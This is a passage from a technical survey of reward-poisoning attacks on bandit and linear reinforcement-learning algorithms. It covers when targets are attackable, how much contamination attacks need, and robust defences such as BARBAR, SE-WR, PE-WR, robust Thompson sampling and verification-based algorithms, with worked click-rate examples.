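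Even when one target arm is protected, the attacker may still be able to promote another. In the same three-arm example, the attacker can promote (−1, 2), which earns just as little as (0, 1). Under the false parameter (−0.2, 0.4), the mean of (−1, 2) stays at 1, while the other two arms appear to earn 0.4 and 0.6. The algorithm then incurs regret of 2 in almost every round.

### Why the condition is necessary

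If ε can be positive, the reduction behind zeroing applies, except that the attacker reports rewards generated by the false parameter instead of zeros.

For the other direction, we need only one algorithm with sublinear regret that resists every attack using little contamination. If we again ignore the length limit, LinUCB is such an algorithm. Suppose an attack using little contamination succeeded against it. Late in the run, LinUCB would have almost T uncontaminated rewards from the target, so its estimate along the target's direction would be nearly correct and the target's bonus nearly zero. Because LinUCB would still be choosing the target, no other arm's estimated reward could be noticeably higher. LinUCB's estimate of θ would then satisfy the constraints with ε close to 0 or above, which is impossible if the largest possible ε is negative.

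An "unattackable" problem is therefore one that some algorithm withstands, though others may not. A site could run ordinary UCB on the arms (1, 0) and (2, 0) and ignore their vectors. Its regret would still be logarithmic without an attack, but zeroing would defeat it. By the earlier estimate, UCB would pull the rival about 691 times in a million rounds, so the attack would require about 553 units of contamination. Attacking LinUCB requires at least 200,000 units because LinUCB also uses the target's rewards to estimate the rival's.

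### Bandits without structure

An ordinary bandit with K arms is a linear bandit whose vectors are (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, all perpendicular to one another, with θ as the list of the arms' means. If the target's mean is positive, the attacker can carry out the zeroing attack by choosing v = 0, so that every other arm appears to earn 0 and ε equals the target's mean.

Ordinary bandits with a positive target mean can therefore always be attacked, because what the algorithm learns about one arm cannot contradict false rewards from another. Wang, Xu and Wang state the result for any target arm, but when the target's mean is negative, the limit on the parameter's length can prevent the attack. For example, with two arms and a target mean of −0.8, the rival must appear to earn less than −0.8, which makes the false parameter longer than 1.13 and puts it over the limit.

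He and colleagues prove their law on problems of this unstructured kind, so it leaves room for linear problems that are unattackable.

### Contextual bandits with a parameter for each arm

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an attacker can make any contextual bandit algorithm pull an arbitrary target arm almost always, with sublinear changes to the rewards. This earlier result appears to conflict with the existence of unattackable problems.

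In the model used by Garcelon and colleagues, a context vector describes the current visitor, and each arm has its own unknown parameter vector. The mean reward is the inner product of the two and is always greater than 0 and at most 1. Whenever the algorithm pulls a non-target arm, the attacker replaces the reward with random noise of mean 0, so the target looks best for every visitor. They keep the noise distribution fixed to avoid the gap in the proof for ACE, whose subtractions change during the run.

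The two results are compatible because the arms share no parameter. Joining the arms' parameters into one long vector turns the model into a single linear bandit, where each arm's feature vector has the context in its own section and zeros elsewhere. Feature vectors for different arms are then perpendicular, as in an ordinary bandit. The claim about arbitrary targets holds for this model but does not carry over to problems in which the arms share θ.

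For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues prove a bound of order (log T)² on non-target pulls, although they describe the cost as logarithmic in their abstract. They simulated the attack on LinUCB, a linear version of Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and Exp4 (a relative of Exp3 that combines the advice of several experts). They ran each algorithm for a million rounds on each of 40 random problems, and on average the algorithms pulled the target more than 97.8 per cent of the time. On data from MovieLens and Jester, a collection of joke ratings, the average was above 94 per cent. In the worst case, linear Thompson sampling pulled the target 77 per cent of the time.

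The same paper describes an attacker who changes the context but not the reward. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the visitor's vector by a large factor. The reward is then small relative to the vector, so LinUCB lowers its estimate of the arm's parameter. With a factor of 5, an arm that earns 0.6 appears to earn 0.12. The attacker has to predict the algorithm's choice, which is possible because LinUCB is deterministic. With 30 per cent of the arms as targets, the attack raised LinUCB's share of target pulls from 29 to 99 per cent on synthetic data. For linear Thompson sampling, the share rose only from 27 to 31 per cent on synthetic data, but it reached 97 per cent or more on the two real data sets.

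### Attacking without knowing the parameter

In practice the attacker must estimate θ, so Wang, Xu and Wang propose a two-stage attack. In the first T₁ rounds, the attacker collects rewards and estimates θ. It then solves the optimisation problem with this estimate and gives up if the target is not attackable. Otherwise, it reports false rewards for the other arms in the remaining rounds. It also has to compensate for the first-stage rewards, which the algorithm has already stored and which contradict the false parameter.

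A longer first stage gives a better estimate but leaves more contradictory data to overcome. Against LinUCB, the attack sets the first stage's length to T₁ = √T, and the contamination and the number of non-target pulls are both of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* makes the trade-off explicit for a similar attack in a more general setting, with a bound whose main terms, √(T·T₁) and T/√T₁, are equal when T₁ = √T.

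The second algorithm they attack is Robust Phased Elimination, which was designed to tolerate contamination (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*). It works in phases of roughly doubling length. In each phase it pulls a selection of the remaining arms, estimates θ from that phase's rewards alone, and discards arms that look clearly worse, with extra allowance for tampering. Here the attack uses T₁ = T^(2/5), and its contamination is of order T^(4/5). The attack does not contradict the algorithm's guarantee, because when the attacker's budget is unknown, the algorithm guarantees sublinear regret only for contamination below about √T.

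These exponents fit a similar trade-off. The algorithm's regret bound contains the square of the contamination. In the false problem, uncorrupted data from the first stage acts as contamination of order T₁, which gives a term of order T₁². This term balances T/√T₁ when T₁ = T^(2/5).

Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(4/5) is about 63,000, before constants and logarithms. Both far exceed the few hundred units that zeroing needs against UCB. Much of the difference comes from estimating θ, which zeroing does not require.

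### Combinations of arms and sequences of decisions

Shared information protects some targets in other structured problems too. In a combinatorial bandit, the algorithm chooses a set of basic options, called a super arm, and sees the outcome of each option it tries. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who reports 0 for every basic option that the target super arm does not use. The target is attackable if its mean reward then exceeds that of every other super arm, and unattackable if some other super arm has a higher mean reward.

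For example, suppose the target action puts a link at the bottom of a page, where half of the readers see it, and another action puts the same link at the top, where all of them do. Both rewards depend on the same click rate, so the other action always looks twice as good. Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct a problem that is attackable if the attacker knows the environment in advance, but not if the attacker has to learn it during the run.

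*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the condition for linear bandits to linear Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and affects which state the algorithm faces next. The process is linear if the mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action. The attacker wants the algorithm to follow a target policy, which prescribes an action in each state. The optimisation determines whether false rewards for other actions can make the policy's action best, counting future rewards, in every state the policy visits, while the rewards for the policy's own actions stay unchanged. With only one decision per episode, this reduces to the condition for linear bandits. In the experiments, a neural network learned linear models of three simulated control tasks, including a running robot. The attack produced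 the target behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases that the condition classed as vulnerable, and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of those it classed as robust. Repeated training on the same task gave different linear models and sometimes different classifications, so the classification of a learned model does not guarantee that the original task is vulnerable or robust.

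## Algorithms designed to withstand the attack

In an ordinary bandit, the rewards of one arm contain no information about another, so an algorithm can protect itself only through how it chooses arms and uses their rewards. Protection is easiest against a weak attacker, who must decide how to alter the rewards before the algorithm chooses an arm.

### Hiding the next choice

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced this attacker in 2018, together with algorithms that tolerate it. In 2019 Gupta, Koren and Talwar proposed a better algorithm, BARBAR. According to Wang and colleagues, its regret is at most of order K log² T / Δ + KC, where Δ is the smallest gap and C is the contamination. BARBAR does not need C as an input, and the bound is linear in T only if C is proportional to T.

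BARBAR divides the run into epochs. In the form that Rangi and colleagues build on, epoch m has three steps.

1. BARBAR plans λ / (estimated gap)² pulls for each arm, where λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂ T / δ) and δ is the failure probability. All the estimated gaps start at 1.
2. In every round of the epoch, it draws an arm at random, with probabilities proportional to the planned pulls.
3. At the end, it estimates the gaps again from this epoch's rewards alone, raising any estimate below 2^(−m) to that value.

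Suppose an attack has made the better headline look bad, so BARBAR is set to show it in only 1,000 of the next 100,000 rounds. To lower its average by 0.4, a weak attacker has to prepare the alteration in all 100,000 rounds, because any of them might be one of the 1,000. That takes 40,000 units of contamination. In general, C units spread over an epoch of N rounds shift an arm's average by about C/N, however rarely BARBAR pulls the arm. The next epoch is at most 4K times as long, so an error of C/N in an estimated gap adds at most about 4KC to the regret there. BARBAR has new averages by the end of that epoch, so most of the damage ends there.

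A strong attacker waits for each draw and alters only the 1,000 rewards that matter, which takes 400 units of contamination. The guarantees of Lykouris and co-authors for unknown contamination fail for the same reason. Zeng and colleagues note that research on robust bandits typically assumes an attacker who cannot see the algorithm's choice, and that much of it therefore does not apply to the attacks in the earlier sections.

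BARBAR has high regret over short horizons, even against a weak attacker, because λ is large. In the headline example with δ = 0.05, λ is about 9,000, and BARBAR would show the worse headline about 385,000 times in a million rounds with no attacker. Its regret would be about 77,000, compared with 550 for UCB. As a share of the maximum possible regret, BARBAR's regret falls to about 0.2 per cent over a billion rounds.

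### Allowing for a known amount of contamination

Against a strong attacker, an algorithm can instead allow for the largest error that contamination could have caused. If the total contamination is at most C, it shifts the average of N rewards by at most C/N. Lykouris and co-authors used this bound against weak attackers, and Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting algorithm, successive elimination with wide confidence radius (SE-WR), also works against strong ones. SE-WR starts with all K arms as candidates and repeats three steps.

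1. Pull every remaining candidate once.
2. Update each candidate's average observed reward.
3. Drop every candidate whose average is below the highest average by more than 2 · (√(ln(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N), where N is the number of times SE-WR has pulled each candidate.

The square root allows for random noise, and C/N allows for the attacker. With probability at least 1 − δ, SE-WR never drops the best arm. (The factor of 2 on C/N is more than it needs. The attacker has one budget for all the arms, so the difference between two averages can be off by at most C/N in total.)

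SE-WR drops an arm with gap Δ once the gap exceeds the allowance, which takes a number of pulls of order log T / Δ² + C/Δ. Each of those pulls loses Δ, so the arm adds log T / Δ + C to the regret, and the contamination term no longer depends on the gap. Adding up the arms gives regret of order

Σ_i log T / Δ_i + KC.

The analysis by Lykouris and co-authors had C/Δ_i for each arm instead of C, which is much worse when two arms have nearly equal mean rewards.

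In the headline example with C = 415, the contamination that defeats UCB, the bound is 69 + 830, or about 900, up to constants. A closer estimate uses the elimination rule with δ = K/T. Without an attacker, SE-WR shows the worse headline about 9,300 times before dropping it, for a regret of about 1,850. An attacker who uses all 415 units to delay that decision can raise the regret to about 2,400, compared with nearly 200,000 for UCB. Once SE-WR has dropped the worse headline, false rewards have no further effect because only one headline remains.

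SE-WR drops arms permanently, which is dangerous if the attacker has a larger budget than it allows for. By the same estimate, an attacker who erases about 2,200 clicks can make SE-WR drop the better headline in its first 7,400 rounds. The site then shows the worse headline for the rest of the run, even if the attacker stops.

### Why the damage grows with the number of arms

No algorithm can improve on the term KC by more than a constant factor. Wang and colleagues prove this with K noiseless problems, an argument they trace to earlier work on linear bandits by Bogunovic and co-authors. In each problem, a different arm has reward ε and all the others have reward 0. Whenever the algorithm pulls the arm with reward ε, the attacker changes the reward to 0, which a budget of C allows C/ε times.

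Until the attacker's budget C runs out, the algorithm receives only zeros and has no information about which arm gives rewards. In its first KC/ε rounds, it must pull at least one arm no more than C/ε times. If that is the rewarding arm, the attacker can set all of its rewards to zero during those rounds, and the algorithm loses ε each time it pulls another arm, for a total regret of at least (K − 1)C. This argument assumes a deterministic algorithm, but randomising changes only the constant. With ten arms and ε = 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 can hide the rewarding arm for 100,000 rounds and cause a regret of 9,000.

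Wang and colleagues put the unavoidable damage from a weak attacker, who can't see which arm the algorithm chooses, at order C, where C is the attacker's budget. An attacker who sees the choice can do about K times as much damage with the same budget, where K is the number of arms, even when the algorithm knows that budget.

Contamination of order R(T), the regret without an attacker, can still cause linear regret here. SE-WR allows for contamination C whether or not anyone attacks, so its R(T) is already of order KC. In the headline example, R(T) is 1,850, and 2,200 units of contamination are enough to defeat the algorithm.

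### Why an unknown budget rules out logarithmic regret

A site rarely knows how much an attacker can spend. Wang and colleagues use the law on R(T) to derive what a guarantee can promise when the algorithm has no budget figure to work with. Suppose its regret is at most of order

T^a + C^b

for every amount of contamination C. Without an attacker, the regret is of order T^a. By the law, some attack with contamination of order T^a then makes the regret linear. But for that attack the guarantee is T^a + T^(ab), which is smaller than T unless ab is at least 1. So b must be at least 1/a. If the regret without an attacker is √T, the contamination term can be no better than C². An algorithm that accepts T^(2/3) can have C^(3/2).

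An algorithm with logarithmic regret cannot also limit the damage from an unknown amount of contamination C to a power of C. If its regret were bounded by order log T + C^b, contamination of order log T would have to cause linear regret, but the bound would allow only about (log T)^b, which is a contradiction for every b. UCB with bounded rewards is consistent with this result because the bound on its regret under attack contains e^C, which grows faster than any power of C.

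The simplest defence is to run SE-WR with an allowance of √(T/K). Its regret is then of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, if C stays below the allowance, but may be linear if C exceeds it. When there is no attacker, its regret grows relative to UCB's as the horizon lengthens. In the headline example, the allowance is 707 units and the regret without an attacker is about 2,600. Over a billion rounds, the allowance is about 22,400 units and the regret about 51,000, compared with roughly 830 for UCB.

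### Lowering the allowance in stages

Wang and colleagues make this defence less rigid with a version that works in phases, PE-WR. Each phase is twice as long as the one before and uses its own averages. The allowance starts at about √(T/K), and in the later phases it halves each time. PE-WR therefore makes its early decisions, which rest on little data, with the most caution. Its regret is at most of order

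√(KT) + KC²,

up to logarithmic factors. The term C² comes from the last phases. The allowance falls below the true contamination C only about log₂ C phases before the end. From then on, the attacker can make PE-WR drop the best arm, but some arm within about 2KC/L of it remains, where L is the length of the phase. The phases still to come last about C·L rounds in total. Multiplying the two gives a loss of order KC².

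Another version runs about log₂ T copies of elimination side by side, with allowances of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A second bandit algorithm treats the copies as its arms and learns which one performs best. The regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), depending on the second algorithm. If K is fixed, PE-WR has the best of the three bounds while C is below T^(4/9). Above that, √(KC)·T^(2/3) is best, and it stays sublinear until C reaches T^(2/3). When there is little contamination, however, this bound is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

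Wang and colleagues tested these algorithms over 200,000 rounds on ten arms that gave rewards of 0 or 1, with means from 0.45 to 0.9. The attacker used the strategy that Jun and colleagues designed against UCB and stopped when its budget of 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 units ran out. When the budget was known, SE-WR's regret curve flattened, while UCB, ordinary elimination and the known-budget algorithm by Lykouris and co-authors did badly. When the budget was unknown, BARBAR and a second algorithm by Lykouris and co-authors failed at 9,000 units, and only the versions that run several copies still had sublinear regret at that level.

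These budgets are far larger than the theory covers. With ten arms and 200,000 rounds, √(T/K) is 141 units. If the hidden constants are around 1, all three bounds for an unknown budget exceed 90,000 at 3,000 units, and 90,000 is the largest regret possible in this problem. The known-budget term KC also reaches 90,000 at 9,000 units. So the good results show that an attack designed for UCB is inefficient against these algorithms. An attack designed for SE-WR or PE-WR might do much better.

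### Thompson sampling with an optimistic correction

Elimination has to treat an arm as possibly good until it can rule out that contamination explains the difference. A Thompson sampler can make a similar allowance without ever dropping an arm. In the robust version by Xu and colleagues, an arm with k pulls has a normal posterior with variance 1/(k + 1), as before, but its mean is now

(sum of observed rewards + C) / (k + 1).

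This is the highest value the mean could have had if the attacker had spent its whole budget on lowering that arm's rewards. The algorithm therefore never underestimates the best arm because of contamination. It overestimates bad arms at first, by up to 2C/(k + 1) if the attacker also raises their rewards. This error shrinks with each pull. A bad arm needs about C/Δ extra pulls before the overestimate stops mattering, which again adds regret of order C per arm.

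Xu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order √(KT ln K) + KC + K. If the contamination budget C is unknown, they replace it in the formula for the mean with √(T ln K / K). This keeps the regret at order √(KT ln K) for any contamination up to that value, but gives no protection above it. The constants in the proof are enormous (one contains 72e^64, about 4.5 × 10²⁹), so the theorem shows how the regret grows but doesn't give a useful numerical bound for any real system.

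Their simulations are a better guide to performance. They used five arms over 5,000 rounds, with two of the attacks by Jun and colleagues and 10 repetitions of each experiment. With a contamination budget of 25, the regret of UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling rose rapidly throughout the run. The regret of the robust version rose in the early rounds and then only slowly, whether or not it was given the budget. For this setup √(T ln K / K) is about 40, so the unknown-budget version should tolerate a budget of 25. Its regret rose sharply once the budget passed a threshold, as the theory predicts. When the algorithm was given the budget, regret grew roughly in proportion to it.

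For the headline example with C = 415, a rough estimate gives a regret of about 620 without an attacker and at most about 1,100 with 415 units of contamination. That is less than half the regret under SE-WR. But an attacker can defeat this algorithm with about 850 units, compared with 2,200 for SE-WR.

Xu and colleagues also treat linear contextual bandits, where one false reward can move the estimated parameter a long way if the context is unlike those the algorithm has seen. Their algorithm gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar contexts, an idea they take from He and co-authors. In simulations with five arms, it performed slightly worse than the algorithm by He and co-authors when the budget was known, and significantly better when it was unknown.

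*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a learned algorithm, AT-DPT, against attackers instead of deriving a correction. In its bandit experiments, a larger attack budget raised the regret of Thompson sampling and of the same learned algorithm without adversarial training, while adversarial training helped AT-DPT recover. Training against an attacker with a budget of 1 also gave some protection against budgets of 3 and 5. These experiments tested particular trained attackers, whereas the bounds above cover every attacker within the budget.

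### Guaranteeing a share of the reward

All the guarantees for an unknown budget end at some power of T below 1, such as √T or T^(2/3). Zuo wanted protection against any contamination that grows more slowly than T. By the law on R(T), sublinear regret is then out of reach, so he measures the share of the achievable reward that the algorithm collects. For any chosen ε > 0, his algorithms collect at least

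(1 − ε) · T · μ* − o(T)

with probability at least 1 − 1/T, once T is large enough. Here μ* is the best arm's mean.

Zuo's "smoothed myopic response" is essentially epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate. It pulls each arm other than the current leader with probability ε/K, so the best arm collects rewards at a steady rate whatever the attacker does. After about C·K / (εΔ) rounds, the best arm has enough samples that contamination C can no longer keep its average reward below another arm's.

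With ε = 0.1, the site keeps showing the headline with the lower average in 5 per cent of rounds. Without an attacker, this loses 10,000 clicks per million rounds. An attacker with 415 units can keep the better headline's average below the other's until the site has shown it 2,075 times, which takes 41,500 rounds. Over a million rounds, the site then loses about 17,500 clicks in total, or 3 per cent of the 600,000 available.

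Zuo's other algorithm, the quantal response, is named after a model of imperfectly rational choice in economics. It divides each arm's average by the highest average and pulls the arm with probability proportional to exp(λ × this ratio), where λ = 2 ln(K/ε). Arms with averages closer to the highest get more pulls, so an attacker regains some control over the exploration. In the headline example with ε = 0.1, the algorithm shows the worse headline in 12 per cent of rounds without an attacker. If an attacker sets the better headline's rewards to zero, the algorithm shows that headline in only 0.25 per cent of rounds.

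The table below compares estimates for the defences on the headline example over a million rounds. The last column gives an amount of contamination large enough to keep the worse headline ahead until the end.

| Algorithm | Regret without an attacker | Contamination that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 550 | 415 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, allowance 415 | 620 | 850 |
| SE-WR, allowance 415 | 1,850 | 2,200 |
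| SE-WR, allowance 707 | 2,600 | 3,300 |
| Smoothed myopic response, ε = 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Quantal response, ε = 0.1 | 23,900 | 1,500 |

In most rows the two figures are close, as the law on R(T) would suggest. The quantal response is an exception. The law only limits how much resistance an algorithm can gain from extra regret, so an algorithm can incur that regret and still gain little resistance. Here the quantal response wastes most of its exploration on the worse headline when nobody is attacking.

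Zuo tested both algorithms on two arms with means 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds. The attacker could remove 1,000 units of reward in total and erased every reward from the better arm until reaching that limit. More exploration led the algorithms to identify the better arm sooner but lowered their reward in the long run. At an exploration rate of 5 per cent, the better arm's observed average would take about 67,000 rounds to overtake the other arm's.

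### Paying to verify rewards

An algorithm that can see only altered rewards has no defence against unlimited contamination, because the attacker could replace every reward. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the algorithm request the true reward in any round, through a secure channel or an audit. Checking every round would make the attack harmless but take a lot of resources, so they work out how few checks are enough.

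Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), first compares the arms using only verified rewards, until it has identified the best one with an error probability of at most 1/T. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores the rewards. The attacker can alter only rewards that Secure-ETC never uses, so the amount of contamination makes no difference. Committing to the wrong arm adds at most T to the regret and happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The regret is of order Σ_i log T / Δ_i, the same as without an attacker, and the expected number of checks is of order Σ_i log T / Δ_i².

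For the two headlines, the first phase could use the elimination rule above with C = 0 and δ = 1/T. It would show each headline about 2,900 times, so the site would check about 5,800 rewards and lose about 580 clicks. Over a billion rounds, the site would check only about 8,600 rewards, fewer than one per 100,000 rounds.

But if the arms are almost equally good, the first phase may last for the whole run. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same rule would have to show each headline more than a million times. Rangi and colleagues designed Secure-UCB, which builds verification into UCB to avoid a separate exploration phase. Whatever the attacker does, its regret and expected number of checks have the same order as those of Secure-ETC. It needs only a logarithmic number of checks even on the best arm, which it pulls in almost every round.

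Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of checks grows only like (log T)^(1−α), for some α between 0 and 1, an attacker can push the regret above order log T. The attacker can make all unverified rewards uninformative, so the algorithm has to learn from the checks alone, and it needs order log T checks to reduce its chance of a wrong choice to about 1/T. For the two headlines, the Lai–Robbins calculation gives a minimum of roughly 170 checks.

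### Deciding the number of checks in advance

Another theorem in the same paper seems to contradict this. If the algorithm may make at most B checks and contamination is unlimited, then for some problem its regret is at least of order

T · √(K/B).

B must be of order T to bring this down to √(KT), the usual worst-case regret without an attacker. Rangi and colleagues conclude that full recovery is impossible with o(T) checks.

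Secure-ETC keeps checking until it has separated the arms, which takes order log T checks for any fixed gap. The impossibility theorem instead fixes the number of checks, B, before the problem is chosen. With B checks, an algorithm cannot reliably detect gaps smaller than about √(K/B), and an undetected gap of that size adds that much regret in a constant fraction of the rounds. For example, a site that commits to 5,800 checks can separate headlines with means of 0.6 and 0.4, but if the means differed by only 0.02, it might choose wrongly and lose up to 20,000 clicks in a million rounds. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the worst-case total is at least of order T^(2/3), because increasing B reduces the T/√B term but adds more checks to the total.

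Secure-BARBAR covers the case where both sides have limits, with B checks for the algorithm and contamination C for the attacker. It adds verification to BARBAR. Each arm gets B/K checks, which Secure-BARBAR uses on the arm's first pulls. From then on, if an arm's average in an epoch differs too much from its verified average, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of a permitted range. With 20,000 checks on the two headlines, that range extends about 0.014 on either side of the verified average, plus one sixteenth of the current estimated gap. For a fixed number of arms, and up to logarithmic factors, the contamination adds at most

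min(C, T/√B)

to the regret. With 20,000 checks over a million rounds, T/√B is about 7,100, so the checks improve on BARBAR's own guarantee only against larger amounts of contamination.

This bound holds only for weak attackers, because Secure-BARBAR still relies on random draws that the attacker cannot see before it acts. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for strong attackers with a known budget by adding verification to the phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and co-authors. They leave open whether a limited number of checks can reduce the C² term for a strong attacker with an unknown budget.
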